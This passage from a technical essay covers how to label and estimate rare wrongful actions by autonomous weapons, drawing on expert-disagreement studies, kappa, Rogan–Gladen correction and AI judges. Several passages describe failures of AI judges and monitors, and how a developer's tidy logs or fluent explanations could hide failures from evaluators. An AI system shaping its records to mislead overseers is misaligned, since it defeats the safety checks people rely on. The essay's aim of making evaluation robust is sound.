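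In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts can apply the proportionality rule reliably. They recruited 289 scholars from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 US and Israeli officers, and a roughly representative sample of 960 US citizens.

Everyone read about two possible attacks in a fictional war. Country B had invaded country A without justification. After two weeks of heavy losses, A had a chance to bomb B's military headquarters, which would bring a considerable strategic advantage. The other target was a fairly small air base, one of three, and destroying it would bring only a tactical advantage. Both targets were next to a densely populated area, and A could not achieve the same result with less harm.

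The researchers first asked whether the target was legitimate, which is a question of distinction. About 91 per cent of the scholars and 97 per cent of the officers accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, compared with 74 per cent of the citizens. The experts broadly agreed, although about one scholar in 11 did not accept what looks like a textbook military objective.

People who accepted the target then chose one of four answers. They could allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, write down the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer. The table gives the numbers people wrote down, from the fuller Hebrew account by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*.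 The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of these numbers.

| Largest acceptable number of civilian deaths | Scholars | Officers | US citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Headquarters: people who gave a number | 66 | 99 | 196 |
| Air base: median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |
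| Air base: people who gave a number | 69 | 99 | 160 |

Even with the extremes removed, the scholars' answers for the headquarters differ by a factor of ten. The averages are useless because a few people wrote enormous numbers. The officers' average for the air base was 30,888 deaths, while their median was 50. A single answer of three million would be enough to produce that average.

The table covers fewer than a quarter of the scholars and fewer than half of the officers, so it may not represent either group well. It also leaves out everyone who chose "no civilians" or "almost any cost", which means the full range of opinion was even wider.

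### The study's three tests

No one can check whether 125 is the right answer, so Statman and colleagues looked for signs of reliability. They examined whether experts agreed with each other, adjusted their answers to facts that should matter, and resisted influences that should not.

All three groups of experts failed the researchers' test of agreement, which divided the width of the middle half of the answers by the median and counted any ratio above 1 as too much spread. When the researchers split the experts by nationality, every group was above 1 for both targets. The ratios ranged from 1.15, for non-American scholars judging the attack on the headquarters, to 5.43, for American officers judging the same attack.

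Americans accepted more deaths than non-Americans and agreed less among themselves, in both professions. The researchers suggest that the two findings are linked, because people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an English account of the research, Statman describes Israeli officers as far less tolerant of civilian casualties than their foreign counterparts. Although the American and Israeli armies teach the same rule, a test judged only by American officers could produce a lower failure rate than one judged only by Israeli officers, even with the same weapon and records.

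Other differences in background explained little. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Combat experience seemed to reduce outcome bias in Broude and Levy's study, but there is no sign here that it helps anyone settle on a number.

The experts were more sensitive to relevant facts than the citizens were. Scholars and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires when the military advantage is greater. The citizens' answers showed no clear difference between the two targets. Experts also chose the two extreme answers less often, which suggests that they understood the principle but differed over how to apply it.

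To test resistance to bias, the researchers varied three details that should make no difference: which target came first, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned a figure of 30 deaths. They concluded that these details influenced scholars and citizens but not officers. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the effects on scholars or citizens in their statistical table reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. I would not choose officers over scholars for a panel on this basis.

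### Facts and politics

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), an earlier paper that shares one author with the study, tested what influences lawyers' verdicts. The researchers gave 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them master's students in law and half working lawyers, a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each expert read one of 16 versions, which combined four purposes for the attack with four levels of risk to other people's rights.

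The chance that an expert called the plan proportionate rose by 20 percentage points when its purpose was to prevent an attack rather than punish one, and by about 24 points when the targets' car was outside the city, where fewer bystanders were at risk. But telling the experts that the attack to be prevented would be severe had no measurable effect, which is odd, because under the rule they are supposed to weigh that kind of advantage.

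Political outlook predicted judgements at least as strongly as any single fact about the plan. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that 90.9 per cent of hawks, 78.1 per cent of centrists and 52.1 per cent of doves would call a given plan proportionate. The gap between hawks and doves is about as large as the combined effect of moving from the riskiest version of the plan to the least risky. The link with politics is a correlation, because researchers cannot assign political outlooks at random, and the experiment covered only one highly charged issue in one country.

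Hawks and doves seem to have responded to the facts in much the same way, but from different starting points. More detailed logs might therefore shift both groups' judgments in the same direction without closing the gap between them. When the researchers counted a plan as proportionate only if it passed four separate questions, fewer plans passed, but political outlook had no less influence on the results.

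A legal verdict can also affect whether people believe the facts. Krebs (2020), in *Law Wars*, showed 1,983 Jewish Israelis a report on an invented incident in the West Bank, in which soldiers chased a Hamas attacker into a market and killed him and several unarmed Palestinians. The report's legal conclusion varied, while its description of events stayed the same except for the number of dead. When the report found no violation, 65 per cent believed its facts, compared with 49 per cent when it reached no conclusion, 44 per cent when it found a violation and 36 per cent when it found a war crime.

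People also believed the report more readily if it came from Israel's defence ministry than from the United Nations. Whether four or 14 bystanders had died made no difference. The participants were ordinary citizens reading about their own country's soldiers, so trained judges may behave differently. Still, these findings are a good reason for testers to settle the factual fields of a record before anyone writes a legal verdict on it, and to keep each judge from seeing the others' verdicts.

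### How bad is the disagreement?

Statman and colleagues conclude that their findings cast doubt on how well the proportionality rule protects civilians, even when both sides try to obey it. If experts can't agree on how much civilian harm is excessive, a commander who sincerely asks for advice may get almost any answer.

Scholars who give very different numbers may still agree about many actual attacks. If the scholars who gave a number had to label a strike on the headquarters, more than three-quarters would allow one that would kill 20 civilians, and at least three-quarters would not allow one that would kill 1,000. At 125 deaths they would split evenly, so two scholars picked at random would agree about half the time. Chatham House's report on proportionality, which Just Security quotes, also treats some cases as evident, such as bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city.

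Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan accept much of this. In a follow-up essay in the 2019 report, they write that experts can reliably recognise extreme cases, and that the treaty's drafters may have had only those in mind when they chose the word "excessive". They would keep the rule but expect courts to convict under it only rarely. They also think that most attacks fall between the extremes. That may be true of air strikes on cities, but is much less likely to be true of a weapon that attacks radars far from any civilians. How much the disagreement matters to a test therefore depends on where the army means to use the weapon.

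Mordechai Kremnitzer, who replied to the study in the same report, attributes part of the spread to different estimates of the military advantage. The scenario described the headquarters as strategically valuable but gave no figure for the lives its destruction would save. A test script can include that figure, which should remove some of the disagreement. It would not remove the other causes he lists, the vagueness of the rule and people's conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians.

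Another respondent, the law professor Amichai Cohen, thinks the researchers were looking for the wrong thing, because the rule is meant to make commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully and give warnings, not to produce a number. He adds that international courts have never convicted anyone for excessive harm unless there was also a failure to take precautions. Judges might well agree more about whether someone made a check than about how many deaths are too many. But none of these experiments tested that, and deciding which precautions were "feasible" also takes judgement.

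De Wijze, a co-author of the original study, and his colleagues go further in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022). They argue that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance, and they suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character. This could be useful for training officers, but it is hard to see how testers could use it to label outcomes, because a conscientious commander can still order a wrongful attack, and software has no character to assess.

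### Why 98.4 per cent agreement can be poor

Counting how often two judges give the same label is a misleading way to measure their agreement when wrongful actions are rare. Suppose two judges review the same 1,000 engagements and each mark ten as wrongful, but only two engagements are on both lists. Their labels match on 984 engagements, yet they disagree on 16 of the 18 that at least one of them marked as wrongful.

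| | Judge B: wrongful | Judge B: not wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: wrongful** | 2 | 8 |
| **Judge A: not wrongful** | 8 | 982 |

The two judges agree on 984 of the 1,000 engagements, or 98.4 per cent. In 982 of those, neither saw a problem. They agree on two of the 18 engagements that at least one of them called wrongful.

*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

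κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each judge picked ten engagements at random, both would call a given engagement wrongful with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and both would clear it with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9802, and κ = (0.984 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.19. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

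If Judge B had cleared all 1,000 engagements without reviewing any of them, the two judges would have agreed on 99 per cent, which is more than before, but kappa would have been zero.

The disagreement does not show in the failure rates either. Both of the original judges report a rate of 1 per cent, so a buyer who saw only the rates would think they agreed perfectly. The rate would be 0.2 per cent if the test counted only the engagements that both judges marked, and 1.8 per cent if it counted those that either marked.

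Agreement on other legal tasks gives some idea of what to expect. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two lawyers decided whether French courts had applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.33, and mostly disagreed about the boundary between fact and law. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts judged whether statements could be prosecuted. Their average agreement score was 0.19 under Greek law, though one pair reached about 0.6 under Italian and British law.

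Training may help judges agree. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), assistants trained to decide whether a court's reasoning was formalistic reached a kappa of 0.65, which the paper calls substantial agreement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts rating compliance with the EU's AI Act scored 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two judges, but the paper considers this too low for strong conclusions. Testers should therefore decide what score they need before they see the results, and not rely on a word like "substantial".

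### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to have had qualified judges independently label the same realistic test records of an autonomous weapon. Participants in the experiments on lethal force read short stories about human decisions. A judge in a weapons test would have sensor logs, confidence figures and a list of the available checks, and would have to consider distinction and precautions as well as proportionality. Those details could resolve some disagreements but create new ones. It is also unknown whether a judge would label the same record the same way a month later.

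Such a study would be hard to design because wrongful actions are rare. If one engagement in 100 were wrongful, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten wrongful cases, too few to measure agreement well. The study could include many more wrongful cases than a real test would produce, but this would change kappa even if the judges stayed the same.

Suppose two judges each identify 80 per cent of wrongful actions and wrongly label 2 per cent of the others as wrongful, and their errors are independent. If half the records are wrongful, their kappa is about 0.63. If only 1 per cent are, it falls to about 0.22. A developer could therefore quote the first figure as evidence that its panel was reliable, although the panel's kappa would be far lower on the records from an actual test. Anyone who publishes a kappa for such a panel should also publish the full two-by-two table, so that readers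 can see how many wrongful actions there were to find and how many both judges found.

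## How do wrong labels distort an estimate of rare failures?

If a panel mislabels only 2 per cent of lawful engagements as wrongful, it would report about 200 wrongful lethal actions in 10,000 engagements by a weapon that never broke the law. A buyer who accepts at most one in 10,000 would then reject the weapon because of the panel's errors.

To calculate how wrong labels affect the estimate, testers have to assume that the reference standard gives one correct label for every engagement. Any other label then counts as an error.

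### From the true rate to the apparent rate

Some engagements labelled "wrongful" are real failures that the judges recognised, and the rest are false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly wrongful actions that the judges mark as wrongful. *Specificity* is the share of all other engagements that they correctly mark as not wrongful. The apparent failure rate is therefore:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

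Suppose a weapon's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judges have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. In 1 million engagements, they would on average produce these labels:

| | Labelled wrongful | Labelled not wrongful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly wrongful** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Not wrongful** | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

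The apparent rate is 10.9 in 10,000, about 11 times the true rate. Only 90 of the 1,090 labelled failures are real, or about 8 per cent. Epidemiologists call this share the *positive predictive value* and know that it can be low when a disease is rare. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give the standard example of a test that is 95 per cent accurate for a disease that 1 per cent of people have. Only 16 per cent of those who test positive have the disease.

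The false alarms also hide differences between weapons. A second weapon with twice the true rate, 2 in 10,000, would have an apparent rate of 11.8 in 10,000. A buyer comparing 10.9 with 11.8 would probably think the two weapons were about equally safe.

If judges caught every wrongful action, the apparent rate would rise slightly, to 11.0 in 10,000, and the estimate would be no better. Raising specificity from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would cut the apparent rate to 1.9 in 10,000. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating how common a disease is, likewise treats specificity as the limiting factor when the true rate is low.

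The same judges would make a very bad weapon look slightly better than it is. A weapon that fails in 20 per cent of engagements would appear to fail in 18.1 per cent. The judges' misses and false alarms cancel out at a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, and above that rate the misses outnumber the false alarms.

### Undoing the errors

Testers who know the sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

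true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it the same way in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The numerator subtracts the judges' expected false alarms, and dividing by the denominator scales up what remains to allow for missed failures. In the example, (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) gives 0.0001, the true rate of 1 in 10,000. If judges were equally likely to label wrongful and lawful actions "wrongful", the denominator would be zero and their labels would contain no information about the true rate.

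The correction can also produce a negative failure rate. In a test of only 10,000 engagements, the same judges would produce about ten false alarms on average. If they labelled eight engagements as wrongful, the formula would subtract ten from eight and give −2.2 in 10,000. With these error rates, about one test in three would give a negative rate by chance.

A negative result in a much larger test suggests that the assumed specificity is wrong. If the judges labelled only 800 of 1 million engagements as wrongful, they could hardly be producing false alarms at a rate of 1 in 1,000. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* used this reasoning on Slovakia's mass testing programme. It assumed that every positive result was false, which gave a lower limit for the test's specificity. Applied to the 1,090 labels in the example, the same method shows that the judges' specificity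 is at least about 99.89 per cent. Unfortunately, that still leaves a wide range of possible failure rates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate in 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.89% | −0.1 |
| 90% | 99.90% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 11.0 |
| 80% | 99.90% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 99.90% | 0.9 |

All six rows use the same 1,090 labels. Changing the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point moves the estimate from below zero to 11 in 10,000, while changing the sensitivity by 20 points barely affects it.

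Researchers made a mistake of this kind early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting the sample to match the county's population, they estimated that between 2.5 and 4.2 per cent of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the official count. They based the test's false positive rate on 401 people known to be uninfected, two of whom had tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the data, allowing for the uncertainty in that rate, and got a range of 0 to 1.8 per cent. A false positive rate of 1.5 per cent, which 401 tests can't rule out, would account for all 50 positives. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that the conclusion was the same if the test detected anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent of infections.

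Edwards and colleagues give a smaller example, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey tested positive for HIV. They estimated the test's specificity from only 32 people without the virus. The correction lowers the estimated rate from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10 per cent.

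### How many known cases are enough?

To measure specificity, testers give the judges engagements that they already know were not wrongful and count the false alarms. The variance formula that Edwards and colleagues reproduce from Rogan and Gladen shows how many they need. If failures are rare and the test itself is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity, and the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

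1.96 × √[specificity × (1 − specificity) / known cases] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the judges from the example and 1,000 known cases, the margin is about 22 in 10,000 on either side of a rate of 1 in 10,000. It takes about 475,000 known cases to reduce the margin to 1 in 10,000, which is just enough to distinguish the weapon from one that never fails. Halving that margin takes 1.9 million. At ten minutes per record, 475,000 cases would take one judge more than 40 years of full-time work.

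The known cases also have to resemble those in the test. A simulator can produce any number of attacks on a lone radar on an empty hill, but judges will rarely mislabel those, so the measured specificity would be too high for engagements in a town. Testers who used it there would correct for too few false alarms and overestimate the failure rate.

Preventing false alarms usually takes less work than measuring them precisely. A panel can prevent them by voting, or by reviewing the 1,090 engagements labelled wrongful a second time. Using software to judge engagements can also save labour.

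### AI judges

Developers of AI systems already do this. An *AI judge* is a large language model that labels the outputs or actions of another AI system. It can label a million records, more than any panel would have time to read. Because it makes mistakes, several papers since 2025 have adapted the epidemiologists' methods to correct its counts.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. They estimate the AI judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its labels with people's labels on a smaller *calibration set*. Their margin of error allows for uncertainty in both the test and the calibration set. In one of their examples, about 200 calibration cases are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is useful for a chatbot that gets 70 per cent of its answers right, but it is far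 too wide for measuring a weapon's rare failures, because 10 percentage points is 1,000 cases in 10,000.

They also show how to divide the calibration cases between the two kinds of label. For the weapon in the example, their formula gives a best split of about 1,000 non-wrongful cases for every wrongful one.

A different method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts with the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the failure rates the AI judge finds in the whole test and in the sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this method copes better with a poor judge than the Rogan–Gladen correction does, though it generally needs new human labels for each system. It also has difficulty with very rare failures, because the labelled sample may contain none. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 5,000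 engagements would contain no wrongful action about 60 per cent of the time.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, uses the corrected rate only to check how much its AI judge's errors might matter. It reports the violations that a program can verify as a lower limit, alongside an uncorrected total that includes the judge's findings. Weapons testers could similarly start by counting the wrongful actions that the script and logs are enough to establish, such as a shot at a person who is a civilian in the script and whom the weapon had classified as one.

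### When the judges find no failures

A developer would most like to report that the judges found no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent engagements is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* engagements without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 30,000 engagements, this limit is about 1 in 10,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article that recommends the rule to surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?".

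The rule of three assumes that the judges would have noticed any failure. With a sensitivity of 70 per cent, they would correctly label only seven in ten wrongful actions, so the upper limit rises to 3 / (0.7 × 30,000), or about 1.4 in 10,000. The testers would need nearly 43,000 engagements in which the judges found no failure to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

The 70 per cent sensitivity is an estimate, which testers get by checking the judges against known wrongful actions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on software that scans AI test records for flaws, notes that such cases are hard to collect when violations are rare. If the judges caught seven out of ten known cases, their true sensitivity could plausibly be between 35 and 93 per cent, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate between 1.1 and 2.9 in 10,000. Testers can script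 more wrongful actions in a simulator, but judges may find scripted failures easier to spot than those a weapon produces on its own.

A count of zero wrongful engagements should also make testers suspicious. Judges with a specificity of 99.9 per cent would mislabel about 30 of 30,000 lawful engagements as wrongful. If they mislabelled none, either their specificity is much higher than that or they hardly ever label anything as wrongful.

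Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a zero count of the second kind in tests of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. Its form had no category for these faults, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The automatic check did not use the form anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

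No formula could have corrected that count. When a check has zero sensitivity and perfect specificity, the numerator and denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction are both zero, so it gives no estimate. The study was small and came from the company behind the agent, but the same mistake could easily happen in a weapons test. Judges might notice a missed precaution and still mark the engagement as not wrongful if their form had no place to record it.

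Even with perfect judges, a clean test is weaker evidence when failures are rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a clean result by how much more likely it is from a safer system than from a more dangerous one. 30,000 clean engagements are fairly good evidence that a weapon's failure rate is 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, because the safer weapon is about 4.5 times as likely to produce them. If both possible rates are 100 times lower, the safer weapon is only 1.5 per cent more likely to produce the same result, which is then almost useless for telling the two rates apart.

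The upper limit is also easy to misuse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in later calculations. An army that multiplied the limit of 1 in 10,000 by 100,000 expected engagements would forecast ten wrongful lethal actions, even though the test is also consistent with none. It might then reject the weapon in favour of an older one whose failures it had forecast from an average rather than an upper limit.

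The rule also cannot be applied to a percentage alone. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that 0 per cent, reported without the number of trials or the rounding, does not even establish that there were no failures. Four failures in 1,000 engagements would also round to 0 per cent.

### When the errors depend on the weapon

So far we have assumed that the judges have the same sensitivity and specificity for every weapon, but one weapon's failures may be harder to recognise than another's. Suppose weapon A typically fails by hitting a clearly marked ambulance. Weapon B typically fails by checking one truck properly, losing it behind a building and hitting a different truck that looks the same. Weapon B's software also writes a fluent explanation of every shot. Suppose the judges recognise 90 per cent of A's wrongful actions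 but only 45 per cent of B's.

| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Truly wrongful | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful actions recognised | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Labelled wrongful | 100 | 55 |
| Corrected count, using the error rates for weapon A | 100 | 50 |

The two weapons are equally dangerous, but B appears twice as safe. The correction doesn't remove this apparent difference because it assumes A's error rates for both.

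Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this mistake. In the terms used here, the corrected rate for a weapon is wrong by:

[true rate × (its sensitivity − assumed sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (assumed specificity − its specificity)] / (assumed sensitivity + assumed specificity − 1)

When failures are rare, almost every engagement is lawful, so small differences in specificity matter most. The judges with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99.9 per cent specificity might assess a weapon whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If they recognise only half as many of its failures as the testers assume, the corrected rate drops by 0.5 in 10,000. If the weapon's tidy logs prevent one false alarm in every 10,000 engagements, the corrected rate drops by 1.1 in 10,000, which is more than the true rate and so hides the failures completely.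 A developer could therefore lower the estimate more by tidying the logs of lawful shots than by disguising wrongful ones.

Fiedler found a severe case of this problem with real AI systems. Two language models answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. An AI judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

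Lee and colleagues argue that their correction still works when the test and the calibration set contain different mixtures of cases, if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. That condition is unlikely to hold for weapons, which can fail in very different ways. Testers should therefore measure the judges' errors separately for each weapon, as Fiedler recommends for language models, even though this multiplies the number of known cases they need.

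Neither Fiedler nor Ameur and colleagues tested whether persuasive explanations mislead judges. Ameur and colleagues do cite an earlier analysis of AI agents that use websites, in which three AI judges recognised 84 to 88 per cent of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 per cent among the longest. Task length may not explain the difference, since long tasks can differ in other ways. Testers can still guard against persuasion by withholding the weapon's own explanations and giving the judges only sensor data and logs.

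Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit, in which the AI judge labels every engagement and people check a random sample. If they check one engagement in ten, each error they find counts as ten. The estimate is then right on average, however bad the AI judge is, if the people apply the reference standard correctly. In a simulation with four AI agents, the usual correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits kept the error in each agent's estimated success rate below 0.3 percentage points on average.

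But such an audit is very noisy when failures are rare. In the example with 1 million engagements, the judges missed ten wrongful actions. Checking 100,000 engagements would find one of the ten on average, and would find none about a third of the time.

### Can disagreement reveal the judges' errors?

Because known cases are so expensive, a way to estimate the judges' errors from their labels alone would be convenient. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published one in 1979. Their method can start from the majority's labels and use them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more reliable judges more weight, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

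If judges make their mistakes independently, the truth is the only reason for them to agree more often than chance, so the failure rate can be estimated from their votes alone. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, from three "wrongful" to three "not wrongful". The frequencies of these patterns add up to 100 per cent, so they supply seven separate numbers, which matches the number of unknowns: the true failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Two judges supply only three separate numbers for five unknowns, which isn't enough.

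The *Hui–Walter method*, which epidemiologists use to evaluate medical and veterinary tests, needs only two judges if they label two groups of cases with different true rates. Their labels then provide six separate numbers for estimating six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists two further assumptions. Each judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and the judges' errors must be independent among cases with the same true label. Weapons testers could compare engagements in open desert with those in a city, where failures are presumably more common. But judges probably also make more mistakes when labelling city engagements, which breaks the assumption of equal error rates.

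Labellers' errors are even less likely to be independent. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, medical tests' errors often aren't independent, because the tests work in similar ways or all do worse on mild cases. Similarly, lawyers who trained in the same army and read the same manual may share a view of the law, and a blurred image is hard for every labeller to assess.

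Suppose a weapon commits 100 wrongful actions in 1 million engagements, and 50 of them are shots at people whom the reference standard protects but all three judges consider lawful targets. All three vote "not wrongful" on those 50, just as they do on hundreds of thousands of lawful engagements, so no analysis of the votes can reveal the mistake. The method would estimate a failure rate of 0.5 in 10,000, half the true rate, and high sensitivity for all three judges.

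Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general result. If the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, and nothing else is known about their accuracy, their votes are compatible with every true rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Adding more judges does not change this. Outside evidence about accuracy does, even if it only sets minimum values:

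(apparent rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ apparent rate / minimum sensitivity

If the apparent rate is 10.9 in 10,000, sensitivity is at least 80 per cent and specificity is at least 99.9 per cent, the true rate lies between 0.9 and 13.6 in 10,000. This range is wide, but it holds even if the judges' mistakes are not independent.

AI judges tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges repeated another judge's wrong answer about twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

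More accurate AI judges can be less independent of one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the paper's measure, the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A mixed group of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, though its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models. More independence is therefore not always worth a loss of accuracy, but testers should not treat agreement among three AI judges as three separate confirmations.

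### What is an error if no verdict is uniquely correct?

All these formulas require a correct label to compare with the judges' answers. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on that label or have a rule for resolving their disagreements. The officers who judged the truck carrying irrigation pipes disagreed, and the case law does not settle which rule should turn their answers into a label.

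Readings of the law differ on whether a man who buries a bomb has regained his protection as a civilian when he is shot on his walk home. Suppose 1 million engagements include 100 actions that are wrongful on any reading, and another 200 that are wrongful only if such a man is protected. A judge who thinks he is protected, and applies that reading without error, labels 300 actions as wrongful. If the reference standard uses the same reading, the judge has made no errors and the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If it uses the opposite reading, 200 of those labels are false alarms, the judge's specificity is 99.98 per cent, and the corrected rate is 1 in 10,000. Both calculations are right. The correction converts a count made under one reading of the law into a rate under another, but it can't show which reading is better.

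*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why people label the same item differently. They may interpret the task differently, make a slip, or find two answers reasonable and have to choose one. The researchers suggest letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable. In an experiment on rating toxic comments, comparing AI judges with a single "correct" label, as is usual, led to the choice of a judge that performed 34 per cent worse than the one chosen when the researchers allowed for several reasonable answers.

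Weapons judges could do the same and mark both "wrongful" and "not wrongful" as reasonable. Testers could then report a range, from the number of actions that every judge considers clearly wrongful to the number that at least one judge considers arguably wrongful. Testers could also see which disagreements were simple mistakes, because a judge who misreads a time in the log or confuses two trucks will usually admit it when shown the record again.

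Testers can still measure and subtract the false alarms caused by judges' accidental errors. If tired judges mislabel one lawful engagement in 1,000, they add about ten false alarms to every 10,000 engagements, whichever reading of the law the test adopts. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no recorded failures also remains valid under each reading, as long as testers use the judges' sensitivity under that same reading.

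The size of the legal disagreement also limits how much a larger test can achieve. With one engagement in 100 like the attack on the truck, the choice of rule changed the failure rate by one percentage point, which is a hundred times the rate the buyer wants to measure. Running ten times as many engagements would reduce the margin of error due to chance, but it would not reduce the difference between the rules.

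## How should a panel label the outcomes?

A larger test does not settle disagreements between judges, so testers need a procedure for combining their verdicts into one label. The best-studied procedure comes from clinical trials. Researchers testing a heart drug count heart attacks, strokes and deaths, but doctors at different hospitals may classify the same illness differently. Many trials therefore send suspected cases to an *endpoint committee* of specialists, who decide whether each case meets the trial's definition, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received.

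### What endpoint committees do

*Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015) reports the advice of a meeting co-sponsored by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A committee should have a written charter that defines each outcome and specifies how staff find cases, which documents the members see, what missing information makes a case impossible to assess, and how votes become a decision. The committee should have at least three members, independent of the company behind the drug. They should vote separately so that one dominant personality can't decide for everyone. They should also judge cases as they occur, because missing documents are hard to recover years later.

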